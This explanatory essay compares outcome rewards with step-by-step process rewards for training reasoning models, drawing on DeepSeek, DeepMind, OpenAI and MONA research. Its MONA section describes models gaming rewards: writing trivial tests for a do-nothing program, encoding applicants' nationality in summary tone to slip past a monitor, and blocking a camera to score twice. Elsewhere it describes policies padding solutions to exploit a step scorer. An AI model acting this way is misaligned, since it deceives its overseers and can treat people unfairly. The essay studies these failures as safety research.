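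An outcome reward is like a combination lock that opens only when every dial is right, while a step reward is like one that clicks at each correct dial. If a response has 20 tokens with two options for each, a learner with only an outcome reward has to try 2^20 responses, or about a million, in the worst case. With a check after every token, it has to test at most 2 × 20 = 40 options. For N tokens with k options each, the number of checks grows like k^N for outcome rewards and like N × k for step rewards, though the full bounds have further factors.

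Whether outcome rewards are enough depends on the base model. If it already writes the correct response with probability α, outcome training needs a number of checks that grows roughly as 1/α, which is practical when α is 15% but not when it is one in a billion. If a base model has practically no chance on 5% of problems, outcome training can bring the error rate down to about 5%, but getting below that may take exponentially many checks. Step rewards avoid this problem because the model only needs a reasonable chance of getting the next token right.

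Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for this pattern in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, using the 500 MATH problems. The post-trained version assigned higher probabilities to correct answers than the base version over most of the range, but both failed completely on the hardest problems.

DeepSeek's results with smaller models also seem consistent with the theory. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, a group of 16 solutions contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups.

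Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result is compatible with the conversion theorem. They describe their barrier as computational and the theorem as statistical. A dataset may contain enough information to score every step, but a learner may still need an enormous number of attempts to find a response that scores well.

Their assumptions favour step rewards, however. The analysis covers only a simplified linear model with fixed internal features. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, so a lucky success is much more likely than on a lock with one combination. Their step checker also never makes mistakes, whereas DeepSeek complained that learned step checkers do, and that a policy learns to exploit them. The result is a good argument for step rewards on problems the base model almost never solves, if a reliable checker is available.

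### The missing comparison

R1-Zero gives only one of the two scores needed to calculate T. To get the other, DeepSeek would have had to train the same base model on the same questions with the same computing power, but also reward correct steps. It published no such comparison. R1-Zero therefore shows that strong reasoning doesn't require step labels, but the model might have done better, or reached the same level sooner, with them.

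DeepSeek's negative experience with PRMs is relevant but hard to weigh, because the trials took place early in the project and the supplement describes the outcome in a paragraph. A better PRM, or a different way of combining it with the answer check, might have done better. The argument about computing power is more convincing. If a PRM takes computing power that DeepSeek could have used for more training, step rewards have to provide a gain just to bring T down to zero.

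It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from the outcome rewards. The pretraining text for V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add these on purpose, but acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened habits the base model already had, and people may have supplied the reasoning steps through the pretraining text rather than as labels.

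DeepSeek tested whether outcome training depends on copying an earlier reasoning model. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates on outcome rewards, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version. This is fairly good evidence that outcome training doesn't depend on such copying, though the base model's training data still included plenty of human mathematics.

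For smaller models, outcome rewards worked much less well than imitating good solutions. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 updates, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions reached 72.6%. R1 had itself learned largely from outcome rewards, so the result isn't evidence for step labels. But it does count against the idea that free exploration always beats imitation, and it suggests that whether outcome rewards are enough depends heavily on model size and training budget.

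DeepSeek's researchers caution that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning without a reliable reward model remains an open challenge. The case for outcome rewards is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

### Disclosures about step rewards

The success of later models can support the outcome-only view only where their developers have described the rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek now has the policy itself judge attempts against written rubrics, and trains its ability to judge along with its ability to answer. A rubric can cover how an attempt proceeds as well as its result, so this approach isn't clearly either outcome or process supervision.

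MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has moved closer to process supervision. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes models for long tasks such as programming and office work, the largest of which has about 230 billion parameters. Their training included dense rewards for intermediate steps, as well as rewards for speed and task performance. So at least one developer of large models has found step rewards practical in reinforcement learning, despite DeepSeek's difficulties. The sign of T can't be inferred from this choice either, because that would require comparison with a matching run without the step rewards.

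A closed model's high score on a mathematics benchmark likewise isn't evidence for either side unless the developer has said which rewards it used, because outcome rewards, step rewards or a mixture of the two could have produced it.

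## The case that it depends on whether answers can be checked

DeepSeek's researchers made their strongest claims for tasks where a program can check the result. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had reached a related conclusion in 2022, in the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. Their models got about the same number of answers right with either kind of supervision, but the models trained only on outcomes more often reached those answers through faulty reasoning. On this view, T is close to zero when only the answer matters and negative when the reasoning must also be right.

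### The DeepMind experiment

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the pencil problem, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. All the policies and reward models started from a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error, the percentage of test problems a system gets wrong, and trace error, the percentage of its right answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, pairs of human raters checked 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten systems.

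The outcome-based policies started from a model given five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. The process-based policies started from a model fine-tuned to imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. The researchers count this as process supervision because the model learns from the whole solution and not just the answer.

Some policies then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a policy repeatedly imitates the best of its own solutions. The team tried three ways of picking them:

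- Final-answer training keeps solutions that reach the right answer.
- ORM training keeps whichever of 96 solutions an ORM scores highest.
- PRM training builds a solution step by step, writing 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one a PRM scores highest.

The team had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they made the PRM by adjusting a trained ORM with those labels. The ORM had already learned from about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each training problem. Comparing the two therefore shows what a relatively small number of step labels adds to a very large number of outcome labels.

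### Similar answers, different reasoning

At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions to every problem. The system then chose one by majority voting or with the help of a reward model.

| Policy training | Chosen by | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) | Range for trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then final-answer training | majority | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Imitation | majority | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
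| Prompt, then final-answer training | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 |
| Prompt, then ORM training | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 | 2.6–8.4 |
| Imitation, then ORM training | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 | 0.0–6.8 |
| Imitation, then PRM training | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 | 0.5–7.1 |

Without a reward model, the outcome-based policy got only about 16 more problems wrong than the imitating policy, but its trace error was much higher. Uesato and colleagues give an example, which they picked because its reasoning was bad. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The policy correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2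 and gets the right answer, 12.

The calculations in this solution are all correct, but the sentences around them are nonsense. This is a milder failure than solution B to the pencil problem, which would teach a pupil something false, though both count toward trace error.

The near-tie on final answers depends on having 96 solutions to choose from. When each policy wrote only one, the outcome-based policy failed on 36.4% of problems and the imitating policy on 41.1%. Similarly, ORM training and PRM training had error rates of 12.7% and 12.9% with 96 solutions, but 31.2% and 34.4% with one. So for a system that gets one attempt, this experiment slightly favours outcome supervision. However, the first comparison also differs in using reinforcement learning for one policy and imitation for the other, so the kind of supervision may not be the cause of that gap.

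Process supervision did better when the system could decline to answer. When the system skipped the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell by a factor of about five for the imitating policy but only three for the outcome-based one. The researchers suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when a policy's steps are more reliable, but say this needs more investigation. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of the systems had trained on, error rates were between 60% and 70% regardless of the type of supervision.

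### What the trace-error ranges allow

The ranges in the table come from disagreement between raters. The low figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the high figure counts it if either did. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but the reported agreement statistic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34) implies that raters marking at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 80%, because most of the solutions are sound. Some of the disputed mistakes are trivial. Of five randomly chosen trace errors in the paper's appendix, one was a solution that the researchers considered correct but a rater had rejected because of a blank line.

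The gap in trace error between the outcome-based policy and the imitating one is 3 points if both raters must agree and 14 points if one is enough. With 200 solutions per system, the standard errors of those gaps are about 2.4 and 4.3 points. The direction of the gap is probably right, since it's the same under both criteria, but its size is very uncertain. The differences among the systems with trace errors between 3.4% and 5.5% are too small to be meaningful.

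Uesato and colleagues also overstate one of their findings. They write that every policy trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, 12.4% at best, against 3.8% for the policy that had PRM training. This is true only of policies that had never imitated human solutions. A policy that imitated them before training on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM chose among its solutions. Final-answer training on its own did little harm to a policy that had already learned to reason by imitating human solutions.

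### Whether the amount of supervision explains the conflict with OpenAI

A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process supervision. They attribute the apparent conflict with DeepMind's result to the amount of supervision, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind. In their view, DeepMind compared a little process supervision with a lot of outcome supervision, and the two happened to perform about equally well.

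This explanation is fairly convincing for reranking. When DeepMind's two reward models chose among solutions from the same imitating policy, the PRM led by only 0.7 points, or about nine problems, and 1,560 labelled solutions may have been too few to produce a larger lead. OpenAI's PRM beat its ORM at every level of difficulty, including the easiest fifth of the problems. This counts against the alternative explanation that the results differed because OpenAI used harder problems, where locating a mistake is more useful.

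Lightman and colleagues say process supervision needed less data at DeepMind, whereas Uesato and colleagues say outcome supervision needs less labelling. Both can be right, because the PRM used far fewer labelled solutions than the ORM, but each full worked solution takes a person much longer to write than a final answer.

The explanation is weak for policy training because OpenAI's scaling curves concern only reranking. DeepMind's near-tie between imitation and final-answer training involved no reward model, so extra labels for a PRM couldn't have changed it. More labels might have improved training with the PRM, but that method was also limited by the steps the policy generated. In early trials, choosing one step at a time with the PRM gave about one point more final-answer error than choosing among whole solutions. Often all 96 candidates for a step made the same mistake, so even a better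 PRM would have had no correct step to choose.

Later training experiments don't settle the matter either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) returned to GSM8K with a model of only half a billion parameters. They rewarded each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution, so every training problem had step supervision. Accuracy was 63.7% when they rewarded only steps and 53.8% when they rewarded only final answers.

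That supports the idea that plentiful step feedback helps in training too, at least for a very small model. But the reasoning seems to have got worse. On 45 problems, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 56% before any training. (This contradicts the abstract.) The step-rewarded model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Adding a 10% weight on the final answer raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%. A reward for matching calculations would also have passed the face-mask solution, so it is a poor substitute for a person reading the steps.

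The quality of the step scores seems to matter as well as their quantity. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several reward models in policy training, with the same starting policy, data and budget. Only the paper's own PRM gave substantially better results than training with final answers. Average accuracy was about two points lower with an existing PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team.

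### How outcome labels can teach a model about steps

In DeepMind's experiment, the ORM learned to judge steps without training on any step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. For example, if an ORM marks the two sound steps in solution A as correct, its predictions differ from its training labels but match a human reader's judgment.

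This is partly because the ORM judges a step from the text so far, whereas the outcome may depend on a later mistake. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern at the last step alone, where the ORM has the whole solution. There the two kinds of label differ only for solutions like B, so the ORM was to some extent rejecting right answers with bad reasoning. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. This would also explain why ORM training produced better reasoning than final-answer training, even though both use only outcome labels.

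*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* deliberately uses this effect. Its checker earns rewards only for predicting the outcome, but it also writes a verdict on each step, and those verdicts can serve as a PRM.

Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

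Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned much the same idea into a theorem about policy training. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of solutions with sound reasoning. With DeepSeek's algorithm and a large group of samples, the average advantage of a sound solution is

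(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the solutions are sound and α is 0.9. If flawed reasoning succeeds 10% of the time, sound solutions have an average advantage of +0.80. If it succeeds 60% of the time, this falls to +0.35. If flawed reasoning succeeds more often than sound reasoning, as in the case of the manipulative assistant, the sign flips and training makes the reasoning worse.

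The theorem is about averages, so a solution like B still gets the full reward. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on final answers and had another model judge its reasoning. The share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose throughout training. But even when the trained model got nearly all the easy questions right, many of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. This fits the algorithm, since the model learns nothing from a group of samples whose answers are all right.

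Other results are less encouraging, even within mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models, again using a language model as the judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 26% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Ding and colleagues trained a model of that size on final answers, its accuracy rose, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed around 30%.

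They then treated right answers reached through flawed reasoning as failures during training, and the model's scores on the AIME competition improved, although more slowly at first. This counts against the claim that outcome labels are sufficient wherever answers can be checked, because feedback on the reasoning improved the final answers in a subject where answers are easy to check.

### Reliable and complete measures

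Uesato and colleagues generalize from their results that outcome feedback tends to be appropriate where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and that process feedback is most appropriate elsewhere. A metric is reliable, roughly, if it scores answers correctly and a model can't easily manipulate it. It is complete if it covers everything the developer cares about. Checking that the answer to the pencil problem is 34 is a complete test for someone who only needs the number, but not for a teacher who wants to show pupils how to reach it.

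Chip design is one of their examples of a good fit for outcome feedback. Engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption directly, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Answering factual questions is different, because even a right answer is hard to rely on without seeing its sources. Judging a summary of a whole book is possible but takes a lot of work, so an earlier project gave feedback on summaries of individual parts instead.

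The DeepMind experiment supports the first half of this rule better than the second. It covered only one subject, where outcome labels fixed much of the reasoning too. The policy that started from five worked examples and was then trained with an ORM reached a trace error of 5.5% without any human step labels. The argument that other subjects need process feedback rested mainly on the expectation that flawed reasoning would lead to correct answers more often there.

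Some later work supports this expectation. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model whose outcome training used only multiple-choice questions, and reports that such a model can pick the right letter through completely illogical reasoning. With four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so β starts at around 0.25, whereas a random whole number is almost never the answer to a word problem. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) studied several kinds of logical reasoning and found that training on outcomes alone made models worse at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from observations). Giving a 20% weight to matching a reference solution's steps reversed the decline.

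Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained models on final answers in 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. They tested whether a second model reached the same answer from the written reasoning alone as it did when it could see the question. Training on final answers made this less likely in 17 of the tasks. They then picked eight non-mathematical tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku, where the reasoning had become almost useless to the second model. Fine-tuning the first model on 64 worked explanations before outcome training raised the second model's agreement rate after that training from under 10% to about 65%, and accuracy improved as well. As in the DeepMind experiment, outcome training worked better on a model that had first imitated good reasoning.

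The rule gives less guidance where people can't judge the steps either. A developer might then have to choose between an incomplete measure of the outcome and unreliable judgements of the steps. Uesato and colleagues accept that process feedback requires people to understand the task, and that it can compete with outcome feedback in general only if that understanding improves, perhaps with help from AI systems.

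They still see a safety reason to prefer process feedback, though they had not tested this. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant may still influence what its users want later, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. A developer could keep outcome rewards and penalize manipulation, but the penalty would only apply to manipulation that someone detects.

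## The case that strict process supervision costs capability and is worth the price

The argument about the manipulative assistant works only if training never rewards an action for its later results. Some safety researchers use "process supervision" in this strict sense, where the reward depends only on an overseer's judgment of each action in advance. They accept that this may reduce capability, because a model can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. They think the extra safety will be worth the loss, at least for very capable systems.

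### Judging actions in foresight

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) gave an early statement of this view in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant. They compare two ways to train an adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor expects to turn out well, after a thorough review with AI tools.

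Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system end to end for one final metric could almost always improve that metric. They knew of no way to make more structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks, and end-to-end systems had already replaced them in computer vision and language processing. But they claimed that process supervision had a capability advantage on tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect.

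How much capability is lost depends on the overseer. In chip design, for example, strict process supervision can teach a model only the decisions an expert would approve. Process-based methods need human understanding to compete, and Uesato and colleagues suggest improving it by training the people who give feedback, working with experts, or having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

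### Step scores with and without later rewards

Adding step scores to an outcome reward doesn't make process supervision strict, because each step usually still gets credit for the scores of later steps. A policy can therefore learn to take a step that scores badly if doing so raises the scores that follow.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the strict version into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize the expected value of

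r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

where r_1 is the immediate reward, the other terms are rewards for later actions, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. MONA maximizes only

r_1 + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can think far ahead but mustn't use the action's observed consequences. This rules out step rewards derived from outcomes, like the advantages that Jia and colleagues studied.

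In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, said that some people had originally used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does. The term later came to mean step-level feedback in general, including training that still optimizes the sum of the step rewards.

A two-step example shows the difference. A model writes tests for a program, and an overseer rates them. The model then writes the program. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, but the designers want a program that passes a separate set of hidden tests. These figures are invented and assume γ = 1.

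| Tests the model writes | Overseer's rating | Own tests passed | Total reward | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total of the tests' rating and the share of tests the program passes, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses the same rewards but trains the test-writing step on the rating alone, so the model learns to write thorough tests. It then trains the programming step on the share of tests passed.

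The tax T is the ordinary method's score minus MONA's, and its sign depends on which score is used. MONA appears to reduce capability when T is calculated from the total reward (1.7 − 1.4 = +0.3), but the hidden tests give a T of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the model trained with MONA is better at programming.

The same example can show a real loss. Suppose the tests in the second row looked trivial but specified the problem so well that the resulting program passed every hidden test. The training rewards would be the same and MONA would still reject those tests, but T on the hidden tests would now be 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4. MONA rules out both good and bad strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

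### Measured and intended reward in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments that they had designed to produce reward hacking over several steps.

In the coding environment, which works like the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then a program. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The rating counted a tenth as much as the programming reward. After about 500 updates, the model under ordinary training had learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

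In the loan environment, the model summarized a fictional loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The training labels matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. With +1 for matching the label and −1 otherwise, the best possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

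MONA scored about 0.4, while ordinary training scored well above that. The ordinary model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". The monitor caught almost none of this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and kept the labels, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's reward hardly changed.

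Camera Dropbox is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. The measured reward is +1 per box, while the intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Cheating therefore scores 2 on the measured reward and 0 on the intended one, not counting a small penalty for each move.

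*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The Camera Dropbox averages below follow from those rates, ignoring the penalty for moves. Farquhar and colleagues give the coding environment results only as plots and a description.

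| Environment | Score | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | measured: training reward | higher | lower |
| Coding | intended: separate, high-quality tests | lower | higher |
| Loans | measured: match with biased labels | well above 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Loans | check on intended behaviour: same, with nationalities swapped | much lower than before | about 0.4 |
| Camera Dropbox | measured: +1 for each box | 1.91 | 1.00 |
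| Camera Dropbox | intended: +1, then −1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

In all three environments, MONA did worse on the measured reward but better by the designers' standard. In Camera Dropbox, T is +0.91 on one reward and −0.92 on the other. For loans, the intended behaviour is to decide without considering nationality, and the biased labels can't directly measure whether an agent does this. If cash flow is the fair criterion, an agent that follows nationality matches every label but makes the fair decision only 70% of the time, while an agent that follows cash flow always makes the fair decision but matches only 70% of the labels.

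These results show that the effect on capability can change sign, but not how often it would in practice. The researchers chose situations where the measured reward was wrong and cheating took more than one step. They also built a repeated-auction environment, but ordinary training never settled into the collusion they expected, so MONA had no hack to prevent. Gemini could already solve the kind of problems used in the coding environment, so they left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer. Some of its progress may therefore have come from recovering skills it already had. Lindner told Filan that measuring the trade-off properly would require more realistic settings.

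The coding result also depends on the rater giving better tests higher scores. Filan pointed out that if the rater scored trivial and thorough tests the same, MONA would not favour either. Lindner agreed, but thought the rater had favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to, and that a human overseer would probably find the trivial ones odd too.

### How much a better overseer recovers

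In principle, the loss of measured reward can be zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval correctly gives the future reward under that policy. If the approval instead gives the future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so T on the measured reward is at most the gap between the expert and the best possible policy.

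The expert's result can be a low bar, but MONA may far exceed it because judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself. An AI trained on his approval might therefore become much better at research than he is.

Go is a useful test of this hope. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included "Move 37", which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some of the new openings found by Go programs would be harder to learn, since people may need to look about ten moves ahead to see why they work. He proposed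 training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur, which would give a direct estimate of the capability lost.

Heath measured the loss with an imperfect overseer, on a very small scale. In Camera Dropbox, DeepMind had based its approval on a policy already optimal for the intended reward. Heath replaced this perfect overseer with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and used the difference between them as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

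That is an enormous loss, but much of it may come from too little training. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, while DeepMind's runs had about a million. Heath also ran most settings only once. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task may never learn enough to cheat. Longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back.

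Developers can also recover capability by letting the model do more before each judgement. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents in Camera Dropbox generally performed better when training counted rewards several moves ahead, but they also cheated more as the horizon grew. Even with a very noisy overseer, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. In the interview with Filan, Lindner advised developers to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm. With better oversight, they could lengthen that step, for instance to an hour of an agent's work.

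Forecasting the outcome more accurately doesn't always make an overseer better. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

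Filan raised a similar objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer might approve the first paragraph of a book because they expect the book to sell, without realizing that it will sell as propaganda. Filan concluded that the risk comes from an overseer who can foresee a good result but not the bad way it comes about. Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely with a person who imagines the steps along the way. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In the coding environment, some programs listed the expected answer to each test, until a penalty on long programs discouraged this.

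### Whether developers would accept the loss

A method that lowers the measured reward may have few users. One reader of Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay argued that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it end to end for the final metric. A LessWrong commenter suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome more accurately. This second objection applies even to developers who care about safety, because a more accurate outcome reward would reduce hacking without limiting the model to strategies its overseer recognizes.

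Stuhlmüller and Byun had already answered the worry about competition. They expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, if those systems were good enough by then. They therefore wanted researchers to develop the methods early, and thought future laws might help. The reader who raised the worry also thought process-based systems could succeed commercially, because a company can reuse separate, understandable components in many products instead of training a new system for each.

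For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring first and don't recommend MONA, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. But they warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, because a model can learn to evade the monitor. They would use MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, or where models have become too capable for people to detect their hacks.

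Lindner told Filan that MONA doesn't have to match the best that outcome training could achieve, as long as it produces systems that exceed human ability and can do useful work such as alignment research. He pointed out that developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, which is close to MONA. Agents that work for hours or days would need a bigger change because somebody would have to judge their approach along the way, and Lindner expects that feedback to be expensive.

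Developers would most plausibly switch to MONA after failures they noticed, but its main advantage is against failures that go unnoticed. A developer who hasn't detected a hack sees only the measured reward, which is lower with MONA. A small set of careful tests, too expensive to use in training, could reveal the difference, as the separate tests did in the coding experiment. Without such tests, the developer would have to accept a lower measured reward to prevent a problem that may not exist.

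## Whether gains in ranking carry over to training

MONA gives up measured reward on purpose, but most attempts to train on step scores aim to raise accuracy. They usually start from a PRM that ranks solutions well, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI's claim of a negative tax is based only on ranking, and the main reason to doubt it is that DeepSeek tried a PRM in training and dropped it. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether a PRM that ranks solutions well also works well as a training reward.

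### Why a good ranker can train badly

Suppose a PRM gives its highest scores to a certain kind of nonsense that the policy writes once in 10,000 solutions. With 100 samples per problem, the nonsense appears for only 1% of problems, so it lowers reranking accuracy by at most about one percentage point. With OpenAI's 1,860 samples per problem, it would appear for 17% of problems, but the policy would still write it once in 10,000 solutions because reranking doesn't change the policy.

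A training run of 5.3 million solutions, like R1-Zero's, would contain about 530 pieces of this nonsense even if it stayed equally rare. It would become more common, though, because each piece earns a high reward and each update makes similar ones more likely. Training therefore finds and reinforces solutions that the PRM overrates.

The PRM's scores also become less reliable as the policy changes. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on solutions from the same generator whose solutions it later ranked. A policy in training drifts towards solutions unlike any in its PRM's training data, and the PRM's scores for these may mean very little. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

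### Summed scores and needless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran one of the first direct tests. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics questions. The baseline's only reward was a success reward for each correct final answer, and other runs added scores from an ORM or a PRM.

Before training, the model Gao and colleagues used solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training with success rewards alone raised this to 30.6%. Adding the ORM made no difference, probably because the trainer can already check whether an answer is right, so an estimate adds nothing. Adding the PRM's scores for each step reduced accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues describe both reward models as strong rankers but publish no ranking scores for them, so we can't tell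 from this experiment alone how well either one ranks solutions.

The policy had learned to add steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored above 0.9, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. Even the emoji scored 0.20, and the scores for this solution added up to 146.

The PRM's labeling method may be partly to blame. Another model finished each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. By that rule, a step that does nothing counts as correct as long as the other model can still solve the problem.

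If a PRM scores a solution's three useful steps at 0.9 each, they sum to 2.7. Ten trivial steps at 0.95 each sum to 9.5, even if they never reach the answer. Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 5, which raises the useful solution's total to 7.7, still below 9.5.

They proposed two corrections. Clip replaces each score by

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one loses something. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The step before last keeps its full score and the last step gets only the success reward. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the score of the first step.

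A third correction scores the whole solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method called PURE on this rule. The table applies each rule to the two solutions and also shows the product of the step scores, which OpenAI used for reranking.

| Rule | Three useful steps at 0.9 | Ten trivial steps at 0.95 | With 5 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
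| Sum | 2.7 | 9.5 | 7.7 against 9.5 |
| Clip, with η = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 5 against 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5.9 against 0.95 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 5 against 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5.9 against 0.95 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.60 | 5.73 against 0.60 |

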